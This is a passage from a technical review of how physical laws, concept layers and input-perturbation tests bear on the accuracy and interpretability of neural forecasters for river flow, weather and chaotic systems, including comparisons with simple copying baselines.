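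The hydrologist Keith Beven suggested in 2020 that strictly enforcing mass conservation might hurt forecasts, because errors in rain and river data can prevent the measured amounts from balancing. *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process* (Frame, Kratzert and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 530 US basins with two rainfall datasets whose long-term totals disagree. It compared an LSTM, a mass-conserving LSTM and SAC-SMA, a traditional model made of equations for water stored in the soil. The scores below are median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiencies, where a perfect forecast scores 1 and always predicting the average flow scores 0.

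| Rainfall data | LSTM | Mass-conserving LSTM | SAC-SMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daymet | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| NLDAS | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

Frame and colleagues conclude that enforcing mass conservation generally harms prediction but explains little of the gap between neural networks and traditional models. The second conclusion is well supported, since the constraint accounts for 0.01 of the 0.12 gap on Daymet. The harm is less certain. The differences between the two networks' medians are within the margin of error, and on a related score the mass-conserving network beat the ordinary LSTM in 282 NLDAS basins and lost in 249. The ordinary LSTM's forecasts did carry more information about the observed flow, scoring 0.40 to 0.37 on Daymet and 0.39 to 0.37 on NLDAS.

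The comparison with SAC-SMA also does not isolate the effect of the equations, because SAC-SMA was fitted to each basin separately, while both networks were trained on all the basins together.

An LSTM can get the long-run total about right without any constraint. In *Toward Routing River Water in Land Surface Models with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024), an unconstrained LSTM's streamflow over nine years matched the runoff entering each basin about as well as the river gauges and a physical model did. An accurate forecast of a process that conserves mass should do this. However, a model can match the river and still get the rest of the water budget wrong. In *HydroTuring* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues built a simple model that sends 15% of its water to an unreported sink. After calibration, it still scored a Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency of 0.93, against 0.97 for a version that conserves water.

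### When a built-in law is worth having

A constraint is most useful when many models fit the data. With the form x(n+1) = a·x(n) − x(n−1) built in, three noise-free readings of a pendulum determine the forecaster. For example, readings of 0, 0.5 and 0.866 give a = 1.732. A linear forecaster with separate weights for the last 12 readings has 12 unknowns, and no record of an undisturbed sine wave, however long, determines them all. Such data can't distinguish the recurrence from copying an earlier reading, but the built-in form allows only the recurrence.

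With plentiful, varied data, the network can learn much of the information that a physical constraint would provide. This fits experience in hydrology, where physical constraints have tended to help networks trained on one basin more than networks trained on many.

The guarantee also matters more than a small change in accuracy for some uses. Frame and colleagues recommend strict mass balance for simulations of the whole Earth, where small unexplained losses could eventually drain the global water cycle. Their results and those of Gruver and colleagues give reason to doubt that an imposed law is what makes a network accurate, but the law may still be worth imposing for its guarantee.

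### Layers of named concepts

A concept bottleneck model turns its input x into a short list of named quantities, called concepts, c = g(x), and computes its output from those concepts alone, ŷ = h(c). If h is a simple equation, such as ŷ = b₀ + b₁c₁ + b₂c₂, a reader can see exactly how each concept affects each forecast. This holds for every input because the output depends on x only through c. The encoder g is still an ordinary network, so the equation doesn't explain how g computes the concepts.

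The concepts can also carry information that their names don't suggest, which researchers call leakage. Suppose one concept has the label "moving right" and the encoder outputs 0.6 for a slow pendulum and 0.9 for a fast one. A reader sees "yes" in both cases, but the second stage can recover the speed. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage formally as

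I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The predicted concept Ĉ reveals more about the answer Y than the true concept C does.

Low leakage doesn't prove that a concept layer works as intended. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four image classifiers and found 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck and 0.002 for a design called ECBM. ECBM scored lower because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

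Designers have used statistical summaries and temporal-logic formulas as concepts for time series. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) uses typical patterns found in the recordings as concepts and assigns each new stretch of a recording directly to one of them. This removes the separately trained concept predictor, one possible source of leakage.

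### DORIC's concepts and equations

Ma, Gao and Tran (2025), in *Signals, Concepts, and Laws*, combine a concept layer with a physics penalty. Their transformer, DORIC, reads the last 120 values of a series and compresses them into five concepts. During training, a penalty pulls each concept towards a statistic of the recent readings:

| Concept | Target |
|---|---|
| Level, c₁ | average of the last 25 readings |
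| Velocity, c₂ | latest reading minus the one before |
| Power, c₃ | latest reading times velocity |
| Periodic amplitude, c₄ | size of a wave that completes one cycle in 25 readings |
| Volatility, c₅ | standard deviation of the last 25 readings |

Some of the concept names are misleading. The paper lists "exogenous pressure" among the five concepts, but the formulas instead use power, which comes entirely from the series itself. The periodic amplitude is supposed to describe the dominant cycle, but in weather data recorded every 10 minutes, 25 readings cover only about four hours, so it misses the daily cycle.

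The central equation relates the concepts to the rate at which the series y changes:

dy/dt = β₀ + β₁c₁ + β₂c₂ + β₃c₃ + β₄c₄ + β₅c₅ − γ(y − c₁)

The concepts push the series up or down, and γ pulls it back towards its recent level. This form includes the pendulum recurrence. With β₂ = 1, γ = 0.268, β₁ = −0.268 and the other coefficients zero, the change in one step is c₂ − 0.268y. After readings of 0 and 0.5, the next value is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.134 = 0.866.

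The physics penalty is the sum of five squared residuals. One compares the forecast with this equation, and the other four relate the concepts to each other. Two of those four conflict with any movement in the series. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, they are

R₂ = (c₂ − previous c₂) − c₃/y

R₃ = c₃ − y·c₂

If R₃ is zero, c₃/y equals c₂, and R₂ reduces to minus the previous velocity. R₂ and R₃ can therefore both be zero at every step only if the velocity is always zero. For example, a series that rises by 1 each step has no acceleration, but R₂ is zero only if the acceleration is 1.

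Ma and colleagues compare R₂ to Newton's second law, but it penalises movement, which would tend to smooth the forecasts. This may be part of why, as they report, DORIC's humidity forecasts vary less than the real readings. They attribute the reduced variation to too heavy a penalty on a quantity that has no strict conservation law. Exchange rates and flu cases have no such law either, so a penalty that helps on those series is more likely to be discouraging erratic forecasts than enforcing physics.

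### What DORIC's results show

The table gives mean squared errors on the six datasets. AR is an autoregressive model, which predicts each value as a weighted sum of earlier ones. The last column gives the lowest error among the other neural networks tested.

| Dataset | DORIC | DORIC, no physics penalty | AR | Best other network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 0.138 | 0.171 | 0.497 | 0.129 |
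| Road traffic | 0.313 | 0.442 | 0.420 | 0.360 |
| Weather | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.147 |
| Flu-like illness | 0.869 | 1.122 | 1.027 | 0.877 |
| Exchange rates | 0.051 | 0.081 | 0.082 | 0.117 |
| Electricity transformers | 0.111 | 0.165 | 0.034 | 0.164 |

DORIC has the lowest squared error on three datasets. When absolute error is also counted, it has the best result in seven of twelve comparisons, although the abstract claims eight. On the weather dataset, the errors of DORIC and AR are about a twentieth of the lowest error among the other networks. A gap that large suggests that the methods may not have forecast the same measurements.

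Ma and colleagues call the transformer data the "sole exception" to their finding that the physics penalty improves generalisation, but in their own breakdown the penalty lowers the error on that dataset from 0.165 to 0.111. The dataset is instead exceptional because AR's error on it is less than a third of DORIC's. The size of the penalty's benefit is also unclear. Removing the penalty raises the average error from 0.328 to 0.547 according to the main text, but from 0.248 to 0.332 according to the dataset-by-dataset figures.

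None of these experiments shows that the concepts drive the forecasts. The paper describes the five concepts as the only route for information, but the component that makes the forecast also receives the latest reading directly, so it could copy that reading without using the concepts. This component is a small neural network, and the penalty encourages it to follow the equation but doesn't force it to. The mean squared gap between the network's output and the equation's fell below 0.001 within eight passes through the training data. That is encouraging, but where a series barely changes between steps, an equation that predicted no change could also come close to the network's output.

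Training without the concept targets raised the average error to 0.698, so the targets help training, but this doesn't show how the finished model uses the concepts. Ma and colleagues also plot correlations between the concepts and changes in the series, but these could appear even if the forecast didn't depend on the concepts. They recommend a better test, in which one concept is changed slightly while the others are held fixed, to check that the forecast changes as the equations predict. They report no results from this test.

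*ConceptTS* (2026) includes a similar test of a different forecaster. Flipping that forecaster's concepts changed its forecasts fundamentally, which is good evidence that it relies on its concept layer. Replacing the predicted concepts with the true yes-or-no labels made the forecasts slightly worse. The predicted values carry extra information, such as the difference between "somewhat cold" and "very cold", so the labels alone don't fully explain the forecasts.

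### Forecasters that are already formulas

AR needs no concept layer or surrogate, because the formula is the model:

y(t) = a₀ + a₁y(t−1) + a₂y(t−2) + … + aₚy(t−p)

The pendulum recurrence is an AR model with a₁ = 1.732 and a₂ = −1. As with temporal decision trees, accuracy is the main thing left to test, and it varies a great deal. On electricity use, AR's error is nearly four times that of the best network.

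Combining a formula with a network doesn't always improve on the formula. An earlier concept-layer transformer used an AR forecast as one of its concepts, but in Ma and colleagues' results, AR alone beat the transformer on four of the six datasets.

River models such as SAC-SMA are also sets of equations. *Using Machine Learning to Discover Parsimonious and Physically-Interpretable Representations* (2024) explores an approach between these models and larger neural networks, using small networks made of a few mass-conserving units. Each unit has a water store and gates, like a cell of the mass-conserving LSTM. The candidate designs it uses have two or three stores and one to three flow paths, few enough to show in a diagram.

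### Quantities that mean something to the user

De Felice and colleagues argue that a deep time-series model is interpretable only if its variables mean something to the people who use it. Obeying a physical law, as the physically constrained linear system described earlier does, is not enough. They define a model as semantically aligned if its internal variables equal concepts the user already reasons with and the relations between those variables satisfy constraints the user accepts. For example, an engineer who monitors a machine might want to see overheating, accumulated thermal stress and wear. If a dense network linked these quantities, the engineer could read their values but not see how one affected another.

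The mass-conserving LSTM meets this standard only in part. A cell's value is a physical quantity, such as 31 mm of water, but nothing in the architecture identifies the water as snow, soil moisture or groundwater. DORIC's concepts have explicit formulas, but "power" on a currency series is the exchange rate times its latest change, which is unlikely to mean much to a trader. Interpretability depends on the user, so one expert can understand a network that another cannot.

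In a forecast, the quantities must also keep their meaning at every step. If a model predicts thermal stress ten steps ahead, its internal variable must still equal the accumulated exposure to heat at that point. De Felice and colleagues warn that without this requirement, the match between variables and the concepts they represent could decay exponentially over time. They also acknowledge that a full check is generally impossible, because people can observe a concept only on a limited sample of series. A variable could therefore match its concept on all of those series but not on new inputs.

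## Changing the inputs to see whether forecasts respond as physics requires

A model can forecast every recorded series well and still fail on inputs nobody has recorded. An investigator can test for such failures by changing an ordinary input in a way whose effect a physical law determines, then checking whether the forecast changes by the right amount.

### Raising one reading

An investigator can test a model on the steady pendulum, whose last two readings were 0 and 0.5, by raising the latest reading to 0.6. The pendulum has now moved further in one step, so it must be going faster. The recurrence gives a next reading of 1.732 × 0.6 − 0 = 1.039, which is 0.173 higher than before. After calculating this, the investigator runs the model on the original and altered windows and compares the change in its forecast with 0.173.

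Two other forecasters should receive the same pair of input windows. The first is a physical simulator, which gives the expected response when the law is too complicated to solve by hand, as it is for the atmosphere. The second is a forecaster with no physics in it, such as one that copies past values. If it also passes, the test is too easy.

| Method | Original forecast | Forecast after the change | Response |
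|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | 0.866 | 1.039 | +0.173 |
| Copy from 12 steps back | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0 |
| Sine fitted to the last 12 readings | 0.866 | 0.880 | +0.014 |

More data from steady swings could not distinguish these methods. Held-out data usually come from the same source as the training data, so their inputs vary together in the same ways. A forecaster can therefore score well on them while relying on an input that merely accompanies the cause. Changing one input while holding the others fixed separates the two.

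Under the law, the correct response depends on whether the extra 0.1 is treated as a disturbance or, in Yule's terms, an error of observation. The forecast should rise by 0.173 if it is a disturbance and stay the same if it is an error. A model trained on noisy readings should discount one odd value, as the 12-reading fit does. The same ambiguity complicates tests of weather models.

### Disturbing an average atmosphere

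Pangu-Weather (Bi et al., 2023) is a transformer that forecasts global wind, temperature, humidity and pressure. Bi and colleagues trained it on data for 1979 to 2017 from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and imposed no physical equations. It consists of four separately trained networks, with time steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours.

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, added local disturbances to the average atmosphere for a season. They computed each step as

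x(t+1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f

where x is the state of the atmosphere, N is Pangu, x̄ is the seasonal average and f is an optional steady push, such as heating. The bracket removes Pangu's own drift away from the average. With no disturbance and no push, the atmosphere stays at x̄ forever, so anything that happens is a response to the disturbance. The average is smoother than any single day in the training data.

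| Change to the input or output | Pangu's response |
|---|---|
| Heat part of the tropics by 0.1 °C per day | Winds converge near the heating, and waves spread towards both poles over 20 days |
| Add a trough high above the western North Pacific in winter | Storms and fronts develop downstream; storms are much weaker in summer |
| Lower the 500 hPa pressure surface by 100 m, with no matching wind | Wind starts from rest and comes nearly into balance in about 6 hours |
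| Add a weak low over the tropical Atlantic in late summer | The low grows into a hurricane only if it is deeper than about 5 hPa |

All of these agree with meteorological theory and observation. The third test is especially demanding. Air should first flow towards the low and then, in the northern hemisphere, turn to the right because the Earth rotates. In Pangu's forecast, the wind was blowing inwards at about 5 m/s after one hour. After three hours it had reached about 10 m/s and turned clockwise, and after six it ran nearly parallel to the contours of the low. Around a similar low on the equator, the wind turned more slowly, as it should.

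In the hurricane test, Hakim and Masanam also set the humidity to zero, and a low that had previously intensified now decayed. Hurricanes draw their energy from the heat released when water vapour condenses, and Pangu has no explicit variable for that heating.

Hakim and Masanam had expected a local disturbance to affect the whole globe immediately, because nothing in the training prevented it. A forecaster that copied the most similar day on record would respond in roughly this way, since it would return that day's weather everywhere. Pangu's orderly responses are good evidence against such copying. But Hakim and Masanam chose the tests subjectively and did not run a physical simulator for comparison, so the results are better evidence for the direction and pattern of the responses than for their exact size.

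### Errors a thousand times smaller

Pangu failed a different test, which was whether it reproduces what meteorologists call the butterfly effect. In simulations of the atmosphere, very small errors in the starting conditions grow quickly in thunderstorms and then spread to larger weather systems. The smaller the error, the faster it grows at first, so more accurate measurements eventually bring almost no improvement in the forecast.

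Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, compared Pangu with ICON, a simulator that solves the physical equations of the atmosphere. They ran both from sets of slightly different starting states for 26 June 2021. In one set, the differences were as large as the current uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere. In the other, they were a thousandth of that size. To measure how far the forecasts spread apart, they used the difference kinetic energy:

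DKE = var(u) + var(v)

Here u and v are the east-west and north-south winds, and the variance is taken across the forecasts.

With full-sized differences, Pangu behaved much like ICON. Its DKE grew at a rate of 2.2 per day after the first day, compared with 1.7 for ICON, and was lower than ICON's by a factor of 1.9 after three days. With tiny differences, Pangu's DKE grew only 3.1-fold in three days and ended about 100,000 times too small. Scoring the forecasts alone would have missed this failure, because the two models' wind forecasts were about equally accurate, with errors of 4.6 to 4.9 m/s after three days.

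Pangu's nearly constant growth rate implies that better measurements could extend weather forecasts without limit. Cutting the initial error by a factor of 1,000 cuts DKE by a factor of a million. At a constant growth rate of 1.7 per day, DKE would take ln(10⁶)/1.7, or about eight days, to grow back to its original level. Another thousandfold cut in the error would gain another eight days, and so on, whereas in ICON the gains shrink towards zero.

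### Fast growth from rounding errors

In a 2026 follow-up, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig tested six AI models with tiny initial differences, this time checking for six signatures of the butterfly effect. Some models behaved differently on a graphics processor (GPU), the hardware they normally run on, than on an ordinary processor (CPU).

| Signature | ICON | Pangu, Aurora; FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on a CPU | GraphCast, GenCast; FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on a GPU |
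|---|---|---|---|
| Fast initial growth | yes | no | to varying degrees |
| Growth concentrated where rain falls | yes | no | no |
| Pattern unlike that of ordinary forecast uncertainty | yes | no | varies |
| Growth begins at small scales | yes | no | partly, through noise |
| Driven mainly by air spreading out or converging | yes | no | no |
| Limit to how far ahead forecasts can reach | yes | no | to varying degrees |

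GraphCast came closest to ICON on initial growth and implied a limit of about 15 days, compared with ICON's 12 to 13. But the growth came from numerical noise scattered across the map instead of from storms. GPUs run these models at reduced precision, and the rounding errors can be larger than the tiny differences being tested. On a CPU, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM lost their fast growth completely, while GraphCast's spread fell by a factor of about five. GraphCast could have passed a test of the growth rate alone without capturing the physics, so it is useful to predict the location, scale and cause of a response as well.

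Newer models that generate many possible forecasts have related problems. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them with a physical forecasting system. AIFS-ENS, GenCast and FourCastNet 3 had realistic amounts of energy at each scale but did not reproduce the expected transfer of energy from small scales to large ones. NeuralGCM-ENS, which computes large-scale motion with physical equations, reproduced the transfer but had too little energy at scales of a few hundred kilometres.

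This study and both of Selz and Craig's studies started their forecasts from 26 June 2021, which Selz and Craig chose for its strong storms over North America. Because all the models were tested on one day, the evidence is weaker than the number of models suggests, although other researchers have since found the same missing growth in networks they trained themselves.

### A fault or the source of the accuracy?

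In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the missing growth to training data that leave out small, fast motions. They tested this on Lorenz 96, a simplified system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks with the same architecture and loss function, varying only how much of the system the training data contained.

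Networks trained on only the slow variables at every tenth step of the simulation forecast those variables well but showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on all the variables at every step showed rapid error growth much like the simulator's, but their forecasts were about seven times worse. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that a network trained on coarse data learns the average effect of the small motions without picking up the errors those motions amplify.

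Pangu shows a similar trade-off. Its 24-hour network gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days but doesn't reproduce the rapid growth of small errors. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran the 1-hour network repeatedly, small errors grew quickly, but the forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days. They don't claim that the 1-hour network reproduces the real butterfly effect, since its errors don't necessarily grow fastest where it rains and it produces too much variation at the smallest scales.

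They also trained networks to predict the past. Friction and similar processes erase information, so running the physical equations backwards makes small errors grow rapidly. A network trained on ERA5 still made useful predictions up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. This suggests it had learned a smoother and more reversible system than the real atmosphere.

Selz and Craig offer a compatible explanation, similar to the example of the pendulum with a noisy reading. The weather states in the training data differ from the true atmosphere by the full measurement uncertainty. Training on them gives a network no basis for responding to a difference a thousand times smaller than that uncertainty, so the best forecast it can learn is nearly the same for both starting states. If this explanation is right, the weak response is a sensible result of the training data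 and loss function, even though it misrepresents the atmosphere.

Nobody can observe the butterfly effect directly, because that would require a second Earth with one small change, so the expected response comes from theory and simulators. Researchers also disagree about how far to trust this reference. Hassanzadeh and colleagues caution that an AI model isn't necessarily wrong just because it disagrees with a numerical model. Selz and Craig conclude that conventional models are more reliable on this question, and their results support that view. After three days, two versions of ICON, with grid spacings of 20 km and 2.5 km, differed in DKE by a factor of about four, while Pangu differed from ICON by a factor of about 100,000. ICON's sensitivity to resolution is far too small to explain that gap, although both versions could share other errors.

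Selz and Craig see no sign that the missing butterfly effect harms ordinary forecasts, where the initial uncertainty is much larger. The missing effect matters more to scientists who want to use an AI model to find out how far ahead anyone could predict the weather.

### Storms left out of training

Removing events from the training data tests whether a model can extrapolate to them, and its forecasts can be compared with real weather instead of a simulator's output. For *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained versions of FourCastNet on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. They trained one version on all the data and others on data without Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones, either worldwide or in one ocean basin. They then tested the versions on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

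All versions were about equally accurate on global weather, but the one trained without strong cyclones could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately. Sun and colleagues found promising signs that a network could learn from strong storms in one region and forecast them in another. One would hope to see this, since the same physics makes cyclones intensify in both regions, but it is less impressive than learning from weak storms to forecast strong ones.

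Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested GraphCast, Pangu and Fuxi on heat, cold and wind records from 2018 and 2020 in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026). The sample for 2020 alone contained 162,751 heat records, according to Physics World. HRES, a physics-based European model, forecast the records better. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang suggests that the AI models behave as if their forecasts were capped at the most extreme values in their training data.

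That ceiling may depend on the input. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, searched for small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona (2022) that would send it along the path of Hurricane Sandy (2012). With the changes they found, the learned weather model produced a more intense storm than Sandy, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower. No observation shows whether the real atmosphere would have done the same. Searching for inputs that produce a chosen output may also exploit the model's errors, so the result should be checked with a physical simulator.

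Results on recent extremes are more encouraging. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (October 2026) evaluated GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN on 178 tropical cyclones. It reports that the operational AI models improved cyclone forecasts in several respects, and that their advantage over a physical forecasting system was larger near cyclones than across the globe. This doesn't contradict the experiment by Sun and colleagues, who removed strong storms from the training data, because a model can forecast severe cyclones well when it was trained on similar ones.

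### Warming a river basin

Investigators can test a river-flow model by changing its temperature or rainfall inputs and checking the predicted flow. Warming should melt snow earlier and increase evaporation, so that less of the same rain reaches the river. Wi and Steinschneider (2022), in *Assessing the Physical Realism of Deep Learning Hydrologic Model Projections Under Climate Change*, trained an LSTM on 15 California watersheds and then raised the input temperatures. Like three process-based models, which use equations for soil and snow to track water, the LSTM shifted runoff from summer to winter. But in some watersheds it wrongly predicted that a larger share of the rain would reach the river. An LSTM trained on more than 500 watersheds across the United States responded more realistically.

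Their 2024 study, *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections under climate change*, used 212 watersheds in the Great Lakes basin and varied a second input, potential evapotranspiration (PET), the amount of water that would evaporate or pass through plants if the ground never ran dry. One formula estimates PET from temperature. Another uses the energy available from sunlight, and its estimates rise less with warming. Earlier research had found that the temperature formula overestimates water loss in a warmer climate.

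With rainfall unchanged, the process-based models predicted median falls in average flow of 17% to 25% using the temperature formula, but only 6% to 9% using the energy formula. The LSTM predicted a fall of 20% even with the energy formula, although it had forecast historical flows much better than the process-based models. A mass-conserving LSTM was relatively insensitive to the choice of formula, so conserving water was not enough to fix the problem.

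A likely reason is that hot days in the historical record also tend to be sunny. An LSTM can use temperature as a stand-in for the energy that drives evaporation, and its forecasts will be accurate as long as the two rise together. Raising the temperature without adding sunlight breaks that correlation, just as raising one pendulum reading distinguishes a model that uses the recurrence from one that copies.

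The outcome of this test depends heavily on the reference. If Wi and Steinschneider had run the process-based models only with the temperature formula, the LSTM's 20% fall would have been within those models' range, and the LSTM would have appeared to pass. The process-based models also don't provide independent evidence, because their equations all use PET to limit evaporation.

In *Metamorphic testing of machine learning and conceptual hydrologic models*, Reichert and colleagues (2024) used a method from software engineering that checks whether an output changes as it should when the input changes, even if nobody knows the correct output. They compared machine-learning models with conventional hydrological models on US basins. The machine-learning models fitted the observed flows better, but their responses to changed inputs sometimes contradicted expectations. The size of a response, and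 even its sign, could depend on the training data. A good fit to past flows therefore did not fully determine how a model would respond to warming.

### Snow in an LSTM's memory

These failures are more surprising given earlier evidence that LSTMs keep track of stored water. In *Rainfall–runoff modelling using Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) networks*, Kratzert and colleagues (2018) described a memory cell that behaved like a snowpack. Its value built up in freezing weather and fell when the temperature rose above freezing, although the network was trained to predict river flow, not snow.

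Lees and colleagues (2022) tested this more widely in *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*. They trained an LSTM on British river basins and used simple regressions to estimate soil moisture and snow from its memory cells. The estimates matched separate data on both, with R² values above 0.8.

A network can track snow in the historical climate and still respond incorrectly to a warmer one. Even if its memory holds the right amount of snow, another part of the network may overstate evaporation. A high R² also doesn't prove that the forecast uses the snow estimate. Changing the inputs could at least make the comparison stricter. If the investigator raises a winter's input temperatures by 3 °C, the snow estimate should shrink and the spring flood should arrive earlier or become smaller. A cell whose value stays the same is unlikely to represent snowpack,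 even if it matched past winters well.

### Unrealistic inputs and what a pass covers

A model may fail such a test because the altered input is unrealistic. Warming the air while leaving sunlight and humidity unchanged may produce days unlike any in the record, and training did not determine the model's output for such days. Failure therefore doesn't by itself show that the network learned nothing about evaporation. It is still a reason to doubt that the model will respond correctly to climate change, since a warmer climate will also bring combinations of conditions that the historical record lacks.

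An investigator can repeat the test with a coordinated change, using a simulator to supply the humidity, wind and sunlight that would accompany the warming. If the model then responds correctly to all of these inputs together, the original failure probably came from the unusual combination. If the response is still wrong, that explanation is much weaker. An unrealistic input doesn't guarantee failure. Pangu, for example, brought wind and pressure into balance from a starting state that hardly ever occurs outside the deep tropics.

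Passing such a test supports a claim about a model's behaviour only over the range tested. One such claim is that Pangu intensifies a low placed at 15°N, 40°W in the average late-summer atmosphere only if the low is deeper than about 5 hPa. Testing other places and seasons could extend this claim, but not to tiny errors in the starting conditions, where Pangu's response is off by a factor of 100,000.

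## Comparing the law with a simpler rule such as copying the past

For a steady pendulum, copying an earlier swing predicts the motion as well as the physical law does. Copying also works surprisingly well on chaotic systems, which never repeat exactly. A dispute over those systems shows how much the choice of baseline can matter.

### A text model and the logistic map

Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems*, gave series of numbers to LLaMA-2, a language model trained on text. Some came from the logistic map, a simple model of population growth:

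x(n+1) = 3.9·x(n)·(1 − x(n))

After a starting value of 0.5, the next two readings are 0.975 and 0.095. The map is chaotic, which means that tiny differences between two starting values grow exponentially even though no chance is involved.

Liu and colleagues gave LLaMA-2 about 1,000 readings, written as three-digit numbers separated by commas, with no instructions or further training. The model gives a probability for each possible next digit, and multiplying the probabilities of successive digits gives a distribution over the next reading. If the first digit is 5 with probability 0.6, and the second is then 2 with probability 0.5, the next reading has a probability of 0.3 of being between 520 and 529.

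They compared this distribution with the true one. For systems without randomness, they measured the error as the squared difference between the true next reading and the predicted mean. For random processes, they used the Bhattacharyya distance, −ln ∫√(p·q), which is 0 when the distributions p and q are identical and grows as they overlap less. In most systems, the error fell roughly as a power of the context length, the number of readings the model had received.

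When Liu and colleagues added noise to the logistic map, LLaMA-2 also predicted how uncertain each next reading should be. That uncertainty depends on the current reading, because noise has almost no effect near 0.5, where the curve is flat, but roughly triples near 0.1. They concluded that language models can accurately recover the transition rules behind a series.

A transition rule can be much simpler than a law. It can be a table of what usually follows each value, which can be filled in from a long record without any equation. One of Liu and colleagues' baselines works this way. For series that jump at random between a few states, it counts how often each state follows each other state, and LLaMA-2's error fell in a similar way to this baseline's. They also showed that LLaMA-2 doesn't just predict a value close to the last one, but they did not compare it with a rule that copies from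 the context.

Some of the results fit poorly with the idea that the forecaster learned a law. A forecaster with the quadratic form built in could find its three coefficients from four consecutive noise-free readings. Its error would then drop almost to the rounding limit instead of declining gradually.

On Brownian motion, in which each reading equals the last one plus a random step, LLaMA-2's error stopped falling after about 100 readings. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the series wandering into new values. A forecaster that looked for similar past readings would run out of matches there, while one that had learned the law could keep refining its estimate of the step size, because the law is the same at every value. The result hints that LLaMA-2 was matching past readings rather than using the law, though it might handle different systems in different ways.

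### Copying what followed last time

Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, proposed a simple copying rule as a baseline:

1. Take the last D readings, called the motif.
2. Find the earlier stretch of D readings closest to the motif.
3. Copy everything that followed that stretch, up to the end of the context.
4. Repeat the copied readings for as long as the forecast requires.

Suppose the context is 1, 3, 2, 5, 1, 3, 2 and D is 2. The motif is the final 3, 2.

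| Earlier pair | Distance from 3, 2 | Next reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 2.24 | 2 |
| 3, 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 2, 5 | 3.16 | 1 |
| 5, 1 | 2.24 | 3 |

The earlier 3, 2 matches exactly, so the rule forecasts 5, followed by 1, 3, 2 and then 5 again.

This rule is more flexible than the seasonal naive method because it chooses how far back to copy from, but it still fails the pea test. After the readings 0 and 1, the closest pair from the old swing is 0 and 0.5, so the rule copies the value that followed that pair and forecasts 0.866. The correct value is 1.732.

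Copying the past can work on a chaotic system because several successive readings usually identify the system's state, even when they record only one variable. Two stretches of readings that look alike therefore come from similar states, and what follows them stays similar until the small difference between those states has grown.

### A test on 135 chaotic systems

The copying rule grew out of an earlier, surprising result. *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems* (Zhang and Gilpin, 2024) found that Chronos, a time-series foundation model, could forecast chaotic systems even though its training data contained no dynamical systems. Its three largest versions beat every network trained specifically on the same readings except NBEATS. This could suggest that broad training had taught Chronos something general about physics.

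The 2025 benchmark used 135 chaotic systems from fields such as neuroscience, climate science and astrophysics, with 20 random starting points for each. Every forecaster received 512 points of context and predicted the next 300, one variable at a time.

Zhang and Gilpin measured time in Lyapunov times to compare fast and slow systems. A small error in a chaotic system grows roughly as e^(λt), where λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent. The Lyapunov time is 1/λ, the time an error takes to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7. An error of 0.001 therefore reaches about 1 after seven Lyapunov times. At 30 points per Lyapunov time, the context covered about 17 Lyapunov times and the forecast covered 10.

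Copying the past had lower forecast error and reproduced the attractor's shape better than Chronos, Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Time-MoE, Moirai and DynaMix (a small model trained on simulated dynamical systems). An attractor is the set of states a system keeps moving through once it has settled down. KL divergence measures how closely the forecast matches the time the system spends in each part of the attractor, with 0 for a perfect match. The table gives the results for the four models that Zhang and Gilpin also tested at other sampling rates.

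| Forecaster | Time before error passes a limit (Lyapunov times) | Absolute error at one Lyapunov time | KL divergence of attractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 2.15 | 0.233 | 0.122 |
| Chronos | 1.68 | 0.297 | 0.173 |
| TimesFM | 1.07 | 0.440 | 0.345 |
| Time-MoE | 0.92 | 0.377 | 0.354 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.79 | 0.491 | 0.346 |

The rule's accuracy depended little on the motif length, so careful tuning doesn't explain the result. The rule's lead was less complete on four other tasks, covering turbulence, heartbeats, electronic circuits and coupled oscillators. Copying was among the best three on every task and measure, but Moirai had a lower error on turbulence and TimesFM reproduced the circuits' attractor better.

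### Why copying improves as a power of context length

Copying the past also produces a power law like the one Liu and colleagues reported, and Zhang and Gilpin can predict its exponent from the geometry of the attractor.

If points lie along a line, doubling the distance from one of them doubles the number of neighbours within that distance, and if they lie on a surface, it quadruples the number. In general, the number of neighbours within a distance ε grows as ε^d, where d is the correlation dimension. For a chaotic attractor, d is a measure of fractal dimension and is usually not a whole number.

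A context of L points has about k·L·ε^d points within ε of the latest state, where k is a constant. The nearest one lies at the distance ℓ where this number is about 1:

k·L·ℓ^d ≈ 1, so ℓ ∝ L^(−1/d)

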